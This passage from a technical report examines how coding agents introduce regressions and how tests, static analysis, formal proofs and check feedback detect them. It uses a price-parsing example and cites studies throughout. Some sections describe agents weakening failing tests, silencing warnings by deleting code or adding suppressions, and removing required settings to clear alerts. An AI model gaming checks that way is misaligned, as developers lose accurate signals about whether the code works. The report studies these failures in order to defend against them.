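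Running the new tests on the old code is more useful for listing what has changed. In the web shop, `test_dollar_sign` and `test_blank_price` both fail on the old function. The developer asked for the dollar-sign change and can quickly say whether the blank-price change was intended.

Mutation testing finds tests that check too little, like the one that accepted a script for the wrong shell. Agents seldom use it unprompted. Even Opus 5 tried to make mutants for only 33 of the 165 programs in TestSuiteBench. Mutation testing also doesn't show whether a test's expectation is correct. For example, a mutant of the agent's `parse_price` may replace `return 0.0` with `return None`, which is the correct code. `test_blank_price` then fails on the correct code, and this failure raises the mutation score.

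A team can also have the tests written by another person or model that hasn't seen the new code. This accounts for the rise from 14% to 25% in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. But another model may misread an ambiguous request in the same way or overlook the same cases. When Egashira and colleagues combined the test suites of Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of mutants detected rose only to 59%, from 54% with Opus 5's suite alone.

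A separate author who sees only the request also has little reason to test blank prices, which the request doesn't mention. Recording tests from the old version before the agent changes anything, as Smolić and colleagues did, protects existing behaviour better, though it records old bugs too. A test recorded from the original `parse_price` would have failed on the agent's version.

These tests help only if they stay unchanged. Agents sometimes weaken a failing test instead of fixing the code, so a project can forbid them to edit existing tests or require a person to approve each edit. Continuous integration can also run the old copies of the tests, even if the agent has edited its own. But some requests change the intended behaviour, and then the old tests have to change too. If people have to approve dozens of harmless edits, they may start approving them without looking.

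Hidden tests like those in the benchmarks are a stronger safeguard. But in an ordinary project someone has to write and maintain them, and the agent learns more about their contents from every detailed failure report.

Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools should report a failing generated test as a possible fault instead of repairing or discarding it. Of the 5,389 generated tests in their study that failed on the faulty code, 626 revealed the planted fault, so a developer would have checked seven or eight false alarms for each real one. In everyday work, where most changes contain no such fault, the proportion of false alarms would be much higher.

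They also advise reviewers to check the expected values in generated tests against the specification or the pull request description, which takes less time than checking the code. A reviewer who reads `assert parse_price("") == 0.0` can see the mistake without opening the function, but only if they know how the shop handles blank prices.

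## What static analysis can detect

The shop's rule for blank prices is visible in `import_row`, but none of the project's tests runs that function. Static analysis can still check the function because it doesn't need an input or an expected output.

This makes static analysis very effective against some mistakes. Suppose the agent had renamed `parse_price` to `read_price`, updated the tests to match, and forgotten to update `import_row`. All the tests would pass, and the next import would crash on its first row. A linter would report the missing name within seconds. The agent's real mistake is harder to find this way, because every name exists and the code is well formed.

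### Five kinds of analysis

| Kind | What goes in | What the tool works out | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter | Usually one file at a time | The structure of the code, which it compares with a list of patterns | Places that match a pattern, such as an unused variable |
| Type checker | The program, with the types its authors declared | What kind of value each expression can have | Places where a value of the wrong kind may turn up |
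| Data-flow analyser | The program | What can happen to each value along the paths through the code | Paths that end in an error, such as a division by zero |
| Interface comparer | Two versions of a program | The functions, parameters and types that each version offers to other code | Differences that can break that other code |
| Prover | The program and a precise statement about it | A proof of the statement | Whether every step of the proof is valid |

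Even a simple linter rule requiring every test to contain an assertion would have flagged `test_empty_price` long before the agent touched the function.

Data-flow analysis goes further and can detect bugs like one in jansson, a C library for JSON data. When the library could not add an item, it sometimes released the memory that held the item's name and then used the name in an error message. By then the memory might have held something else. An analyser follows the path through the code, records that the memory has been released, and reports the later use. The developers fixed the bug by writing the message before releasing the memory. When Chong and colleagues gave the same bug to three models, none fixed it.

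### Why no analyser is always right

Suppose somebody wrote a perfect analyser called `can_return_none`, which takes any function and always answers correctly whether it can return `None`. A programmer could then write this:

```python
def contrary():
    if can_return_none(contrary):
        return 0.0
    return None
```

If the analyser answers yes, the function returns 0.0, and if it answers no, the function returns `None`. Both answers are wrong, so no such analyser can exist. The general result is Rice's theorem. Van den Broek's *Static Code Analysis In Java* explains informally that no program can decide, for all programs, whether a given property holds. The theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written, so a linter can still find every test without an assertion.

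An analyser can find all bugs or report only real ones, but it can't do both for every program. Van den Broek's conclusion that no analyser can do either is slightly too strong. A sound analysis reports every error of the kind it looks for, but to do so it must also report doubtful cases, some of which are false alarms.

Here is a false alarm that a type checker might raise about the original `parse_price`, if its authors had declared that it returns a number or `None`:

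```python
price = parse_price(text)
if text != "":
    total = total + price
```

The checker reports that `price` may be `None`, which Python can't add to a number. But `price` is never `None` on that line, because the original function returns `None` only for blank input. The checker can't detect this because it records only the type of `price`, not its connection with `text`.

Most commercial tools accept some missed errors in return for fewer false alarms. AcaWiki's *A few billion lines of code later* summarises an article by the makers of one such tool, Coverity. They recall that unsound analysis, which can miss errors, was still controversial among researchers around 2000 but later became the norm in commercial products. A developer who finds that nine warnings out of ten are false will probably stop reading them and miss the real error.

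### Wrong by a rule, or only different from before

Most analysers look for code that breaks a general rule, such as never using memory after releasing it. A regression, however, is wrong only compared with what the program used to do. If the shop had always treated a blank price as 0.0, for free samples, and an agent changed the result to `None`, the faulty version would be identical to the function that is correct in this example. An analyser that receives only the new code cannot tell the two cases apart.

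Static analysis can detect some regressions because they also break a general rule. Of the four that Sumner explained after the rewrite of Bun, one came from doing necessary work inside a `debug_assert!`, which a linter could forbid everywhere. A data-flow analyser might have found another, a crash on files with an odd number of bytes. But displaying the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr" breaks no general rule.

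The simplest way for a tool to take the earlier version into account is to run an analyser before and after a change and report only the new warnings. This suits old projects, where a single change would otherwise come with thousands of warnings about code that has worked for years. The tool can't match warnings by line number, since one added line moves everything below it, so it has to compare the kind of warning and the surrounding code.

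A change in one function can cause a warning in another, so a tool that shows only warnings on edited lines will hide some of the most useful ones. A regression can also make a warning disappear. If an agent changes `parse_price` so that it always returns a number and declares that return type, the false alarm about `total + price` goes away, and the change looks like an improvement because the project has one fewer warning.

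Static analysis can also compare the old and new versions of an interface, which is the set of names, parameters and types that other code relies on. If an agent adds a second required parameter to `parse_price`, every existing call will fail, and the comparison shows this without running the code.

A tool can also trace callers by building a graph of which functions call which and following it backwards from the edited function. For `parse_price`, this leads to `import_row` and perhaps to the monthly sales report. The result is a list of places to check for errors, which the tool can also use to choose which tests to run. The list may miss some callers, because Python programs can look up a function by name while they run. It may also be too long to read if half the project uses the function.

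### A type checker on the price function

The shop's functions declare no types, and mypy, a widely used type checker for Python, skips the body of such functions by default. The team therefore has to add declarations before mypy can check anything:

```python
def parse_price(text: str) -> float | None: ...

def import_row(row: dict[str, str]) -> None: ...
```

The first line declares that `parse_price` takes text and returns a number or `None`. If the agent keeps this line and returns 0.0 for blank input, mypy reports no error, because the declaration allows `None` but doesn't require it. The integer 0 would pass too, since mypy's *Duck type compatibility* explains that an integer is valid wherever a `float` is expected.

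But the agent may notice that its function now always returns a number and shorten the declaration to `-> float`. In that case the condition `price is None` in `import_row` can never be true, and the shop can never hold a row for review. By default mypy does not report this either. Two optional settings do:

- `--warn-unreachable` reports code that can never run according to the types, which here is the call to `hold_for_review`.
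- `--strict-equality-for-none` reports the comparison with `None` itself. It works only together with another setting, `--strict-equality`.

mypy's *Error codes for optional checks* illustrates the second setting with almost the same case, a function that takes text and asks whether it is `None`.

Even with the first setting on, mypy avoids spurious warnings by not reporting unreachable statements that raise an error or end the program. If `import_row` had stopped with an error on a missing price instead of holding the row, only the second setting would have exposed the change.

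A project can also turn off `None` checking with an option that mypy's manual calls "evil". `None` then counts as a valid value of every type, so any number could be `None` and mypy has no reason to flag the comparison. mypy's *Common issues and solutions* shows that, under this option, a function declared to return text can return `None` without an error.

With the right settings, mypy reports a problem in `import_row`, a function that the agent never edited. Somebody still has to interpret the warning. *Python type hints* (2021) observes that unreachable code usually indicates a logical error. That error may be in the condition or in the function that supplies the value. The quickest way to silence the warning is to delete the unreachable branch. In the web shop, this would remove the last trace of the rule about blank prices, and a person or an agent that treats warnings as clutter might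 well do it.

All this depends on the agent having changed the declaration. Without that change, a data-flow analyser could still work out that both return statements in the new function produce numbers, so the condition in `import_row` is always false. But it would have to follow values from one function into another, which takes more time and which many everyday tools don't attempt.

### How many faults analysers find

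Most measurements of bug detection use bugs that people wrote. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three popular bug detectors on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects and checked by hand whether each promising warning pointed to the bug. The detectors missed the large majority of the bugs. Each tool found mostly different bugs, so running several helps. A variant of an existing rule would have caught some of the missed bugs, while others were specific to the program's purpose and matched no general pattern.

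Static analysis tools tend to look more effective when they are tested on artificial bugs. According to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* (2022), these bugs are relatively easy to spot because they are usually small changes to a single instruction.

Chong and colleagues ran the Clang static analyser, a data-flow tool for C, on the models' versions of the 212 small changes whose test results appear earlier, and on the developers' own versions. The table compares the developers' code with that of GPT-4o, the largest of the three models.

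| Kind of warning | Developers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Name that doesn't exist | 0 | 31 |
| Syntax error or similar | 0 | 40 |
| Unsafe conversion between types | 34 | 64 |
| Possible use of a null pointer | 23 | 18 |
| Variable used before it has a value | 4 | 4 |
| Memory released twice, or used after release | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 159 |

GPT-4o's code drew 160% more warnings than the developers', but 71 of its warnings were for errors that normally stop a program from compiling. Without those, GPT-4o's code had 88 warnings and the developers' had 61, and the difference comes from unsafe conversions. The projects had accepted all the developers' code and it passed their tests, and Chong and colleagues had switched on some of Clang's experimental checks, so many of the developers' 61 warnings were probably false alarms or risks that nobody minded.

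The manual review shows that little of this concerns whether a change works. The two students judged 143 of GPT-4o's 212 patches wrong. Of these, 29 used names that didn't exist, which a compiler always catches. Another 76 were wrong solutions and 14 were partial fixes. The rest deleted unrelated code or changed nothing, and a patch that changes nothing can't cause a new warning. Chong and colleagues did not match the remaining warnings to individual faults, so the share of faults that Clang detected is unknown.

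In one of these bugs, a C library returned the wrong item from a queue because it used the wrong whole number as the position. The wrong number and the correct one were both valid positions, so the faulty line broke no general rule. GPT-4o's attempted fix referred to a nonexistent field, `head`, which any compiler rejects, and also calculated the position incorrectly. If only the field reference were repaired, the code would compile and still return the wrong item.

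Unlike GPT-4o in this study, a current agent compiles its code and fixes such errors before submitting it, so the faults that static analysis finds most reliably are the least likely to remain.

### Style warnings and real faults

Other studies count warnings in large collections of generated code. The totals can be high even when few of the warnings point to definite mistakes. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for programming contests. On problems of medium difficulty, the linter Pylint reported an average of 9.87 findings per program written by Claude Opus 4. Of these, 8.35 concerned conventions such as naming and layout, 0.72 were suggestions for simplifying the code, and only 0.64 were in the category Pylint reserves for definite mistakes.

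Even that category was a poor guide to whether a program worked. Claude Opus 4's programs that passed the contest's tests also averaged 0.64 such errors. On hard problems, passing programs averaged slightly more than the whole group, 0.51 against 0.40. One likely reason is that contest systems define some names in advance, and Pylint reports them as missing even though they exist when the program runs. Across all the models, errors tended to become rarer as correctness rose, but not consistently. In an extreme case, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's correct solutions to hard problems averaged 59 findings each.

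Sonar, which sells the analyser SonarQube, found a similar mixture in Java. Its study, *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025), had five models solve 4,442 tasks and checked their code against about 550 rules. Between 90% and 93% of the findings were "code smells", weaknesses of design or style such as unused code. Bugs made up 5% to 8%, and security vulnerabilities about 2%.

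These figures also suggest that SonarQube reported no bugs in most of the programs that failed tests. It reported 423 bugs in Claude Sonnet 4's programs, so at most 9.5% of the programs had a reported bug, while about 23% of the model's solutions failed on the tasks that had tests. The two percentages cover different sets of tasks, so this comparison assumes that those sets don't differ greatly.

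Both studies used older models and new, self-contained programs. They show what kinds of warnings a team should expect, but they don't measure how many regressions an analyser would catch, because new programs have no earlier behaviour to break.

Even a low detection rate could be useful if there are few false alarms. Of the 2,000 hypothetical changes described earlier, 100 contained a regression, and 25 of those passed the tests. If an analyser caught 10% of those 25 and raised a new warning on 5% of the 1,900 sound changes, developers would look through 95 false alarms to find two or three regressions. This might be worthwhile for a bank but not for a small web shop. If the analyser flagged only 1% of sound changes, there would be 19 false alarms, which seems reasonable almost anywhere.

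A team can improve these odds by writing its own rules. Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) describes a study in which Mehrpour and LaToza turned problems that human reviewers had found into rules. They concluded that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of all bugs, far more than current linters do. This is an upper limit, because somebody has to think of each rule first. The web shop could forbid any function that reads a supplier's file from returning a fixed number, which would have caught `return 0.0`, but the team would most likely write that rule only after the bug had let a customer buy something for free.

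### Changes that break other code

Comparing interfaces is the one common form of static analysis designed to catch regressions. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pull requests to Python projects with at least 100 stars, 4,798 of them by agents and 1,026 by people. Existing tools such as AexPy compare two complete versions of a package, but the researchers had only the changed pieces of code. They reconstructed each piece as it was before and after the change, parsed both versions, and looked for 17 patterns that can break other code, such as a removed function or a changed parameter.

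They counted patches, meaning the changes that one commit made to one file. Agents made a potentially breaking change in 3.45% of patches and people in 7.40%. The picture changed with the type of work:

| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

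Agents did worse than people at refactoring and at chores, which are routine upkeep such as updating the packages a project depends on. The aim of both is usually to leave the code's behaviour unchanged.

The overall comparison is less favourable to agents than it looks. About 11% of ag pull requests contained a potentially breaking change, compared with 21% of human ones, but the human pull requests were much larger, with about 36 relevant patches each against 5 for agents. Affected human pull requests had roughly 13 breaking changes each, compared with 1.5 for agents, so a modest number of big human changes must account for much of the 7.40% human rate. For the human rates to average 7.40%, new features must make up at least 86% of the human patches, so the human figures for refactoring and chores come from a much smaller part of the sample.

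Some potentially breaking changes are not regressions, because developers sometimes remove a function on purpose, and sometimes nothing else uses it. Two of the researchers checked 94 detections by hand and confirmed 90 and 88 of them respectively, but they confirmed only that the interface had changed.

The method also misses every change that doesn't alter the interface. The agent's `parse_price` keeps its name and parameter, so if the declared return type also stays the same, a comparison finds no difference. The comparison might not report even a narrower return type. In type theory, a function that returns a number can safely replace one that returns a number or `None`, because callers that handle both can handle the number. A tool that follows this rule would treat the agent's change as harmless, but one that lists every changed return type would report it.

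### Machine-checked proof

A prover can answer questions that other analysers leave unanswered, but someone must first state exactly what to prove. For the web shop, the statement could be that the new `parse_price` gives the same result or error as the old one for every string that doesn't begin with a dollar sign.

If the agent had made only the requested change and still returned `None` for blanks, the proof would need two cases. If the string is empty, both versions return `None`. If it is not empty and doesn't begin with a dollar sign, `removeprefix` leaves it unchanged, so both versions apply `float` to the same text. These cases cover every string in the statement, which no number of fuzzing runs could do. The first case fails for the function the agent delivered, so the proof can't be completed, and the failed case is the regression.

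For real programs, people write such proofs in a special language, such as Lean or Rocq, and a small checking program rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Until recently, the difficulty was the amount of work involved. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof for CompCert, a C compiler, took about 3 person-years, and that the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

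Language models have now made formal verification much less laborious. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working with a company called Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

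OSS-Fuzz tests a library through entry points, short programs that pass the fuzzer's data to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover 239 of these. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB.

According to the same description, the proofs don't cover larger inputs or parts of a library that no entry point reaches. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a design much less common than the x86 processors in most servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first one published. Like Claude's proofs, it deals with the compiled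 program, so a compiler bug can't undermine it.

Above all, each proof covers only the property somebody stated. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer, just as a shop can put a product on sale at 0.0 without crashing. But the proofs also cover failed assertions, which suggests a way to prove that a change has caused no regression. An entry point could run the old and new versions of a library on the same input and assert that the results match. Proving that the assertion never fails would show that the two versions agree on every input up to the size limit. As with differential testing, someone would have to exclude the behaviour the change was meant to alter.

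When there is no old version to compare with, the statement to prove has to come from somewhere else. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of Anthropic's software kits into Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the result but warn that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct, because a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They see writing the specification as the new bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about proofs but points out that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

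A model that derives the specification from the code can treat a bug as intended behavior, as fault-enforcing tests do. Given only the agent's `parse_price`, it might specify that a blank price gives 0.0 and then prove it. The checker would accept the proof because the agent's code does return 0.0 for a blank price.

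## Giving agents the results of the checks

When a check finds a fault, a coding agent can start repairing the program immediately. It reads the check's output, edits the code and runs the check again, until the check passes or the agent reaches a limit on time, cost or attempts.

An agent that is given the results of a check tries to make the check pass, which usually requires a correct program but sometimes doesn't. A study of this feedback therefore has to measure whether the program works afterwards, as well as whether the check passes.

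### What a report can contain

Suppose the web shop's team has added the missing assertion to `test_empty_price` and switched on mypy's warning about unreachable code. The agent again returns 0.0 for a blank price and shortens the function's declared type to `float`. It might then receive any of these reports:

| Report | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Verification failed" | Which behaviour is wrong, and where |
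| "`test_empty_price` failed" | What the test expected |
| "`test_empty_price` failed: expected `None`, got `0.0`" | Very little |
| "`import_row`, line 4: this statement can never run" | Whether the mistake is in `import_row` or in `parse_price` |

The last report gives an exact line, but in a function that was correct all along.

Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, measured how much such detail helps. They took ten small programs in Shplait, a language with strict types, and made six versions of each, every one with a single type error. In one version, a function that lists the numbers in a tree inserted a list where a number belonged. The type checker reported a clash between a number and a list of numbers. With the checker switched off, the agent saw only failed tests, one of which expected `[5]` and got `[[], 5]`.

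The agent attempted each faulty program ten times with each of four kinds of feedback. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the final program passed its tests and, where the type checker was on, the type check.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5 | 92.8 | 62.8 |
| Type error without a location | 41.7 | 93.3 | 54.0 |
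| Type error with a location | 47.8 | 94.2 | 65.8 |
| Type error with full details | 52.8 | 95.7 | 69.7 |

More detailed results helped the small Qwen model a good deal and Claude Haiku 4.5 only slightly. The last column comes from versions in which every function and variable had a meaningless two-letter name. Haiku did much worse on these, and a type error without a location helped it less than the failed tests did. Successful repairs typically took a single edit, so the detail seems to have improved the agent's first attempt more than its later ones.

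These repairs improved behaviour, since the programs had to pass their tests. Of the 872 submissions that satisfied the type checker, 854 (97.9%) also passed the tests. But each program had only one fault, a type error, so undoing it was enough to make the program work again. As Krishnamurthi and Flatt point out, the figure could be much lower for programs with several interacting faults. The comparison with failed tests is also slightly unfair, because the prompt told the agent to fix a type error even when the checker was off.

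An error message that describes only a symptom can lead an agent to make the wrong repair. In *SPARC* (2026), a language model wrote tests for C programs and tried to repair the ones that failed. Compiler errors and failed assertions guided it well, but messages such as "detected memory leaks" did not identify the cause. When a test had miscounted the program's memory allocations, the model changed the clean-up code instead of the count, and it repaired none of these tests.

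An agent may also be unable to follow the advice in a report. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested error messages from tools that agents call. Some messages recommended a step the agent could not take, such as running a terminal command when it had no terminal.

### One message after a failure

In an ordinary project, the person who notices a fault often can't say which function caused it. Cuadron and Gupta therefore tested a minimal failure report in BOBA-Bench, their benchmark of 20-request chains. After each request that failed its hidden tests, the agent received one message saying only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work before the next request.

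The message raised the average share of chains that ended with every hidden test passing from 51% to 59% across the ten models. Individual models gained between 1 and 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten the gain could be due to chance. Depending on the model, agents that got the message repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it. A fresh start on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from learning that something was wrong.

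This was an improvement in behaviour. An agent told only that its code failed has almost nothing to fit the code to, so a repair that then passes hidden tests is probably genuine. Repairs also protected later work, since the next request failed no more often after a successful repair than it did on code that had been correct from the start.

However, agents left most failures unrepaired after the single repair round. Cuadron and Gupta report that agents repaired a quarter to a half of failed requests when the message named the failing test, compared with a tenth to a third after the bare message. Elsewhere they give the bare-message range as a third to a half, probably because they ran the experiment under more than one set of rules.

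Repeating the bare "failed" message had less and less effect. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 had repaired about 30% of their failed requests after one round and 54% to 59% after eight, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message. An agent told only that its code failed starts again from its own interpretation of the request, which may be wrong, whereas a test name can show it which part to reconsider.

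Repair rounds left more chains in a working state at the end, but they also caused regressions. The share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since an agent that doesn't know what is wrong may well edit code that was right. A team that reruns only the failed test would miss these regressions, so it should also rerun the older tests after every repair. The repairs required between 47 and 294 extra model calls per chain.

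### When the message is wrong

Checks sometimes reject correct work, as flaky tests do. To measure the harm, Cuadron and Gupta ran 100 chains with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra as the agents and had the grader randomly reject correct submissions, at rates from 10% to 50%.

A single false alarm rarely broke anything, and the code still passed its tests after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. The risk grows over a chain of 20 requests, where two false alarms have about a 4% chance of breaking something and ten have about an 18% chance. In the experiment, rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points. Rejecting every second one cancelled most of the benefit of the feedback, though the agents never did worse than they had without any.

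Large test suites may be noisier than that, because even rare flaky failures add up. But an agent that is told which test failed can rerun it and see it pass, which these agents couldn't do with a rejection that gave no details.

A detailed false alarm may be more dangerous than a vague one. An agent told only that a check failed can review its work, find nothing wrong and leave it alone, but a named test or warning gives it something specific to change. In the lkml library, Claude Fable 5 broke correct code because two outdated tests required a colon. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of false alarm directly.

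### Choosing which tests to run

An agent can only fix failures it sees, and it may not run the test that would fail. A large project's full test suite can take hours, which is too long to run after every edit, so agents often run only the tests closest to the changed file. These tests can miss failures in code elsewhere that calls the changed function.

Regression test selection is an old answer to this problem: a tool finds the tests that depend on the changed code and runs those. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) adapts the idea for agents. Its tool reads a Python project without running it and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. Links in the graph record which function calls which, which file imports which, and which test covers which code. The tool makes many of the links to tests from names alone, for example by matching `test_prices.py` with `prices.py`.

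When a file changes, the tool follows the links to the tests and gives each one a score:

score = 0.7 × *w* + 0.3 × *c*

Here *w* is a weight for the kind of link and *c* is the tool's confidence in it. For a test that covers the changed code directly, *w* is 0.95 and *c* is 1, so the score is 0.965. For a test that reaches the code through one to three function calls, *w* is 0.70 and *c* is 0.56, so the score is 0.658. A test linked only because it imports the changed file scores 0.485. If a test has several links, the highest score counts. By default the tool selects up to 50 tests.

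If the agent edits `parse_price`, the function's three tests would come at the top of the list. The web shop also needs a test of `import_row`, which nobody has written yet. Once written, it would come lower on the list but still be included, because `import_row` calls `parse_price`.

The agent receives the result as a text file that lists the tests for each source file, with 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures. Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model, in a compressed form that runs on a home computer. They compared it with the same model given no extra instructions, and with the model told to write tests before code but given no list of tests to check.

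| | No extra instructions | Told to write tests first | Given the list of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |

The list cut the share of broken tests by 70%, while the instruction to write tests first raised it by more than half. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions took up space the small model needed for the project's code and led it to attempt bigger changes without information about what those changes might break.

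But the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Nearly all the difference in broken tests comes from five tasks in which at least one version of the agent broke all or almost all the tests. In one of them, from the astronomy library Astropy, the agent without extra instructions broke all 322 tests, and the agent with the list broke 12. In the other four, the agent with the list submitted no patch. Without these five tasks, the agent would have broken 156 tests with no extra instructions, 112 when told to write tests first, and 143 with the list.

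The list may therefore have prevented a few disastrous patches without making ordinary regressions rarer. A patch that makes every test fail is also easy to catch by running almost any test. The study had no significance tests, and a second trial on 25 tasks with another small model found no regressions with or without the list. Alonso and colleagues note that the instruction to write tests first may not harm larger models. The idea behind the list is sound, but the study is weak evidence of how much the list helps a current agent.

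### Fewer warnings, but does the program work?

Warnings from static analysis are easy to feed back, because each one comes with a line number and an explanation. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tried this with GPT-4o on 470 short Python tasks. They checked each program with Pylint, a linter, and Bandit, which looks for security weaknesses. They then inserted the warnings into the code at the relevant lines and asked the model for a better version, up to ten times.

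The share of programs with a security warning fell from over 40% to about 13% in the best setting, and the share with a style warning fell from over 80% to about 11%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose only from about 37% to 47%. Static analysis may have contributed little to that rise, because the model also received details of failed tests, and the procedure never replaced a program that passed its tests with one that failed them.

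An example in the paper shows how a warning can disappear while the program gets worse. Bandit warned that a function for counting the rows in a database table inserted the table's name directly into the text of its query, which can let an attacker add commands of their own. GPT-4o applied the standard fix, which is to put a placeholder in the query and supply the name separately. Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved, but the new query always fails because SQLite accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns no count.

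About 5% of the repair rounds added a new security weakness, and GPT-4o introduced 189 syntax errors across all the experiments. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current agent that ran its code would notice a syntax error immediately, but it would notice the broken query only if it tried the function on a real table.

A newer study, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), measured the programs separately from the warnings. The researchers ran the analyser Semgrep after every line a model wrote. When Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged code, gave the model the alert and let it continue from there. They placed the alert either in a code comment or in the user's message, and compared both methods with older ones that repair a finished program. Three models wrote programs for three sets of Python tasks.

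On RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions, four methods based on alerts increased the share of programs that worked and triggered no warnings. The increase was statistically significant for every method on all three models. But when a separate judge assessed security, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose significantly in only 2 of the 12 comparisons. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the best of the three models, putting alerts in the user's message raised the share of working programs without warnings by 47 percentage points, but raised the share of working and secure programs by only 12 points, from 52.5% to 64.4%.

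The judge was a language model, and the two human experts who checked it agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample, so the security figures are approximate. Some of the gain also did not depend on the analyser. DeepSeek reached 63.5% just by criticising and revising its own programs, though this took about ten times as much output.

Many warnings disappeared because the program stopped working. One of the older methods repaired finished programs until Semgrep reported no warnings. It cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs with a Semgrep warning from 74% to 1.4%, but the share of programs that worked fell from about 73% to 47%.

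Lunghi and colleagues also followed individual alerts. For each program and each rule that interrupted it, they compared the program with the one the same model had written without alerts. The table covers all three sets of tasks, with the alerts placed in the user's message.

| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved: the program works and is secure | 18.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
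| Silenced: the alert is gone, but the program is still insecure | 7.9% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Broke: the program worked without the alert and now doesn't | 9.0% | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| No effect, or nothing to fix | 62.1% | 63.8% | 56.6% |
| Already broken without the alert | 2.8% | 9.4% | 11.3% |

Only DeepSeek solved more problems than it caused. The results depended heavily on the type of repair an alert called for. Replacing one XML reader with a safer one is a local change, and it solved more problems than it caused for two of the three models. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, requires rewriting the code around it. DeepSeek removed it in 21 of 33 cases without breaking any programs, while Qwen2.5-72B removed it in 2 of 63 and broke 23 programs.

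In the most worrying result, the models followed an alert that was wrong for the task. In another set of tasks, they wrote web servers that had to accept connections from outside their own container, an isolated environment for running a program. Semgrep has a rule against this because it can expose a server to attackers. The prompt told the models to ignore any advice that conflicted with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases in which the server had worked without the alert. The server then started normally, but nothing outside the container could reach it.

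This also made the security results overstate the improvement. The share of servers written by DeepSeek that the researchers' attacks could break into fell from 32% to 22%, partly because the attacks could no longer reach some of them. The share of servers that worked fell from 66% to 48%.

These studies tested new programs, mostly for security, so they don't measure how often feedback from an analyser prevents a regression, but they do suggest that such feedback can cause regressions. If an agent will remove a setting that its instructions require, it may be at least as likely to remove old behaviour that its instructions don't mention. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that contradict the specification before a model sees them. However, the models they tested wrote single files and couldn't run them. An agent that tried to connect to its server from outside would have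 seen the problem.

### Silencing a warning

In the web shop, mypy's warning about `import_row` is correct and useful, but an agent could get rid of it in several ways. It could restore `None` in `parse_price` and the old declared type, which would repair the regression. It could delete the branch that holds rows for review. Or it could tell mypy to ignore the line:

```python
    if price is None:
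        hold_for_review(row)  # type: ignore[unreachable]
```

Such a comment is called a suppression. Most analysers have something similar so that teams can dismiss false warnings. After any of these edits, mypy reports nothing and the warning count falls by the same amount, but only the first edit stops the shop from selling goods at 0.0.

If a team forbids suppressions, an agent that gets a false alarm has to change correct code instead, as the models did with their web servers. In this example, a ban would make the agent more likely to delete the branch. A suppression at least leaves a mark in the code that a reviewer can search for.

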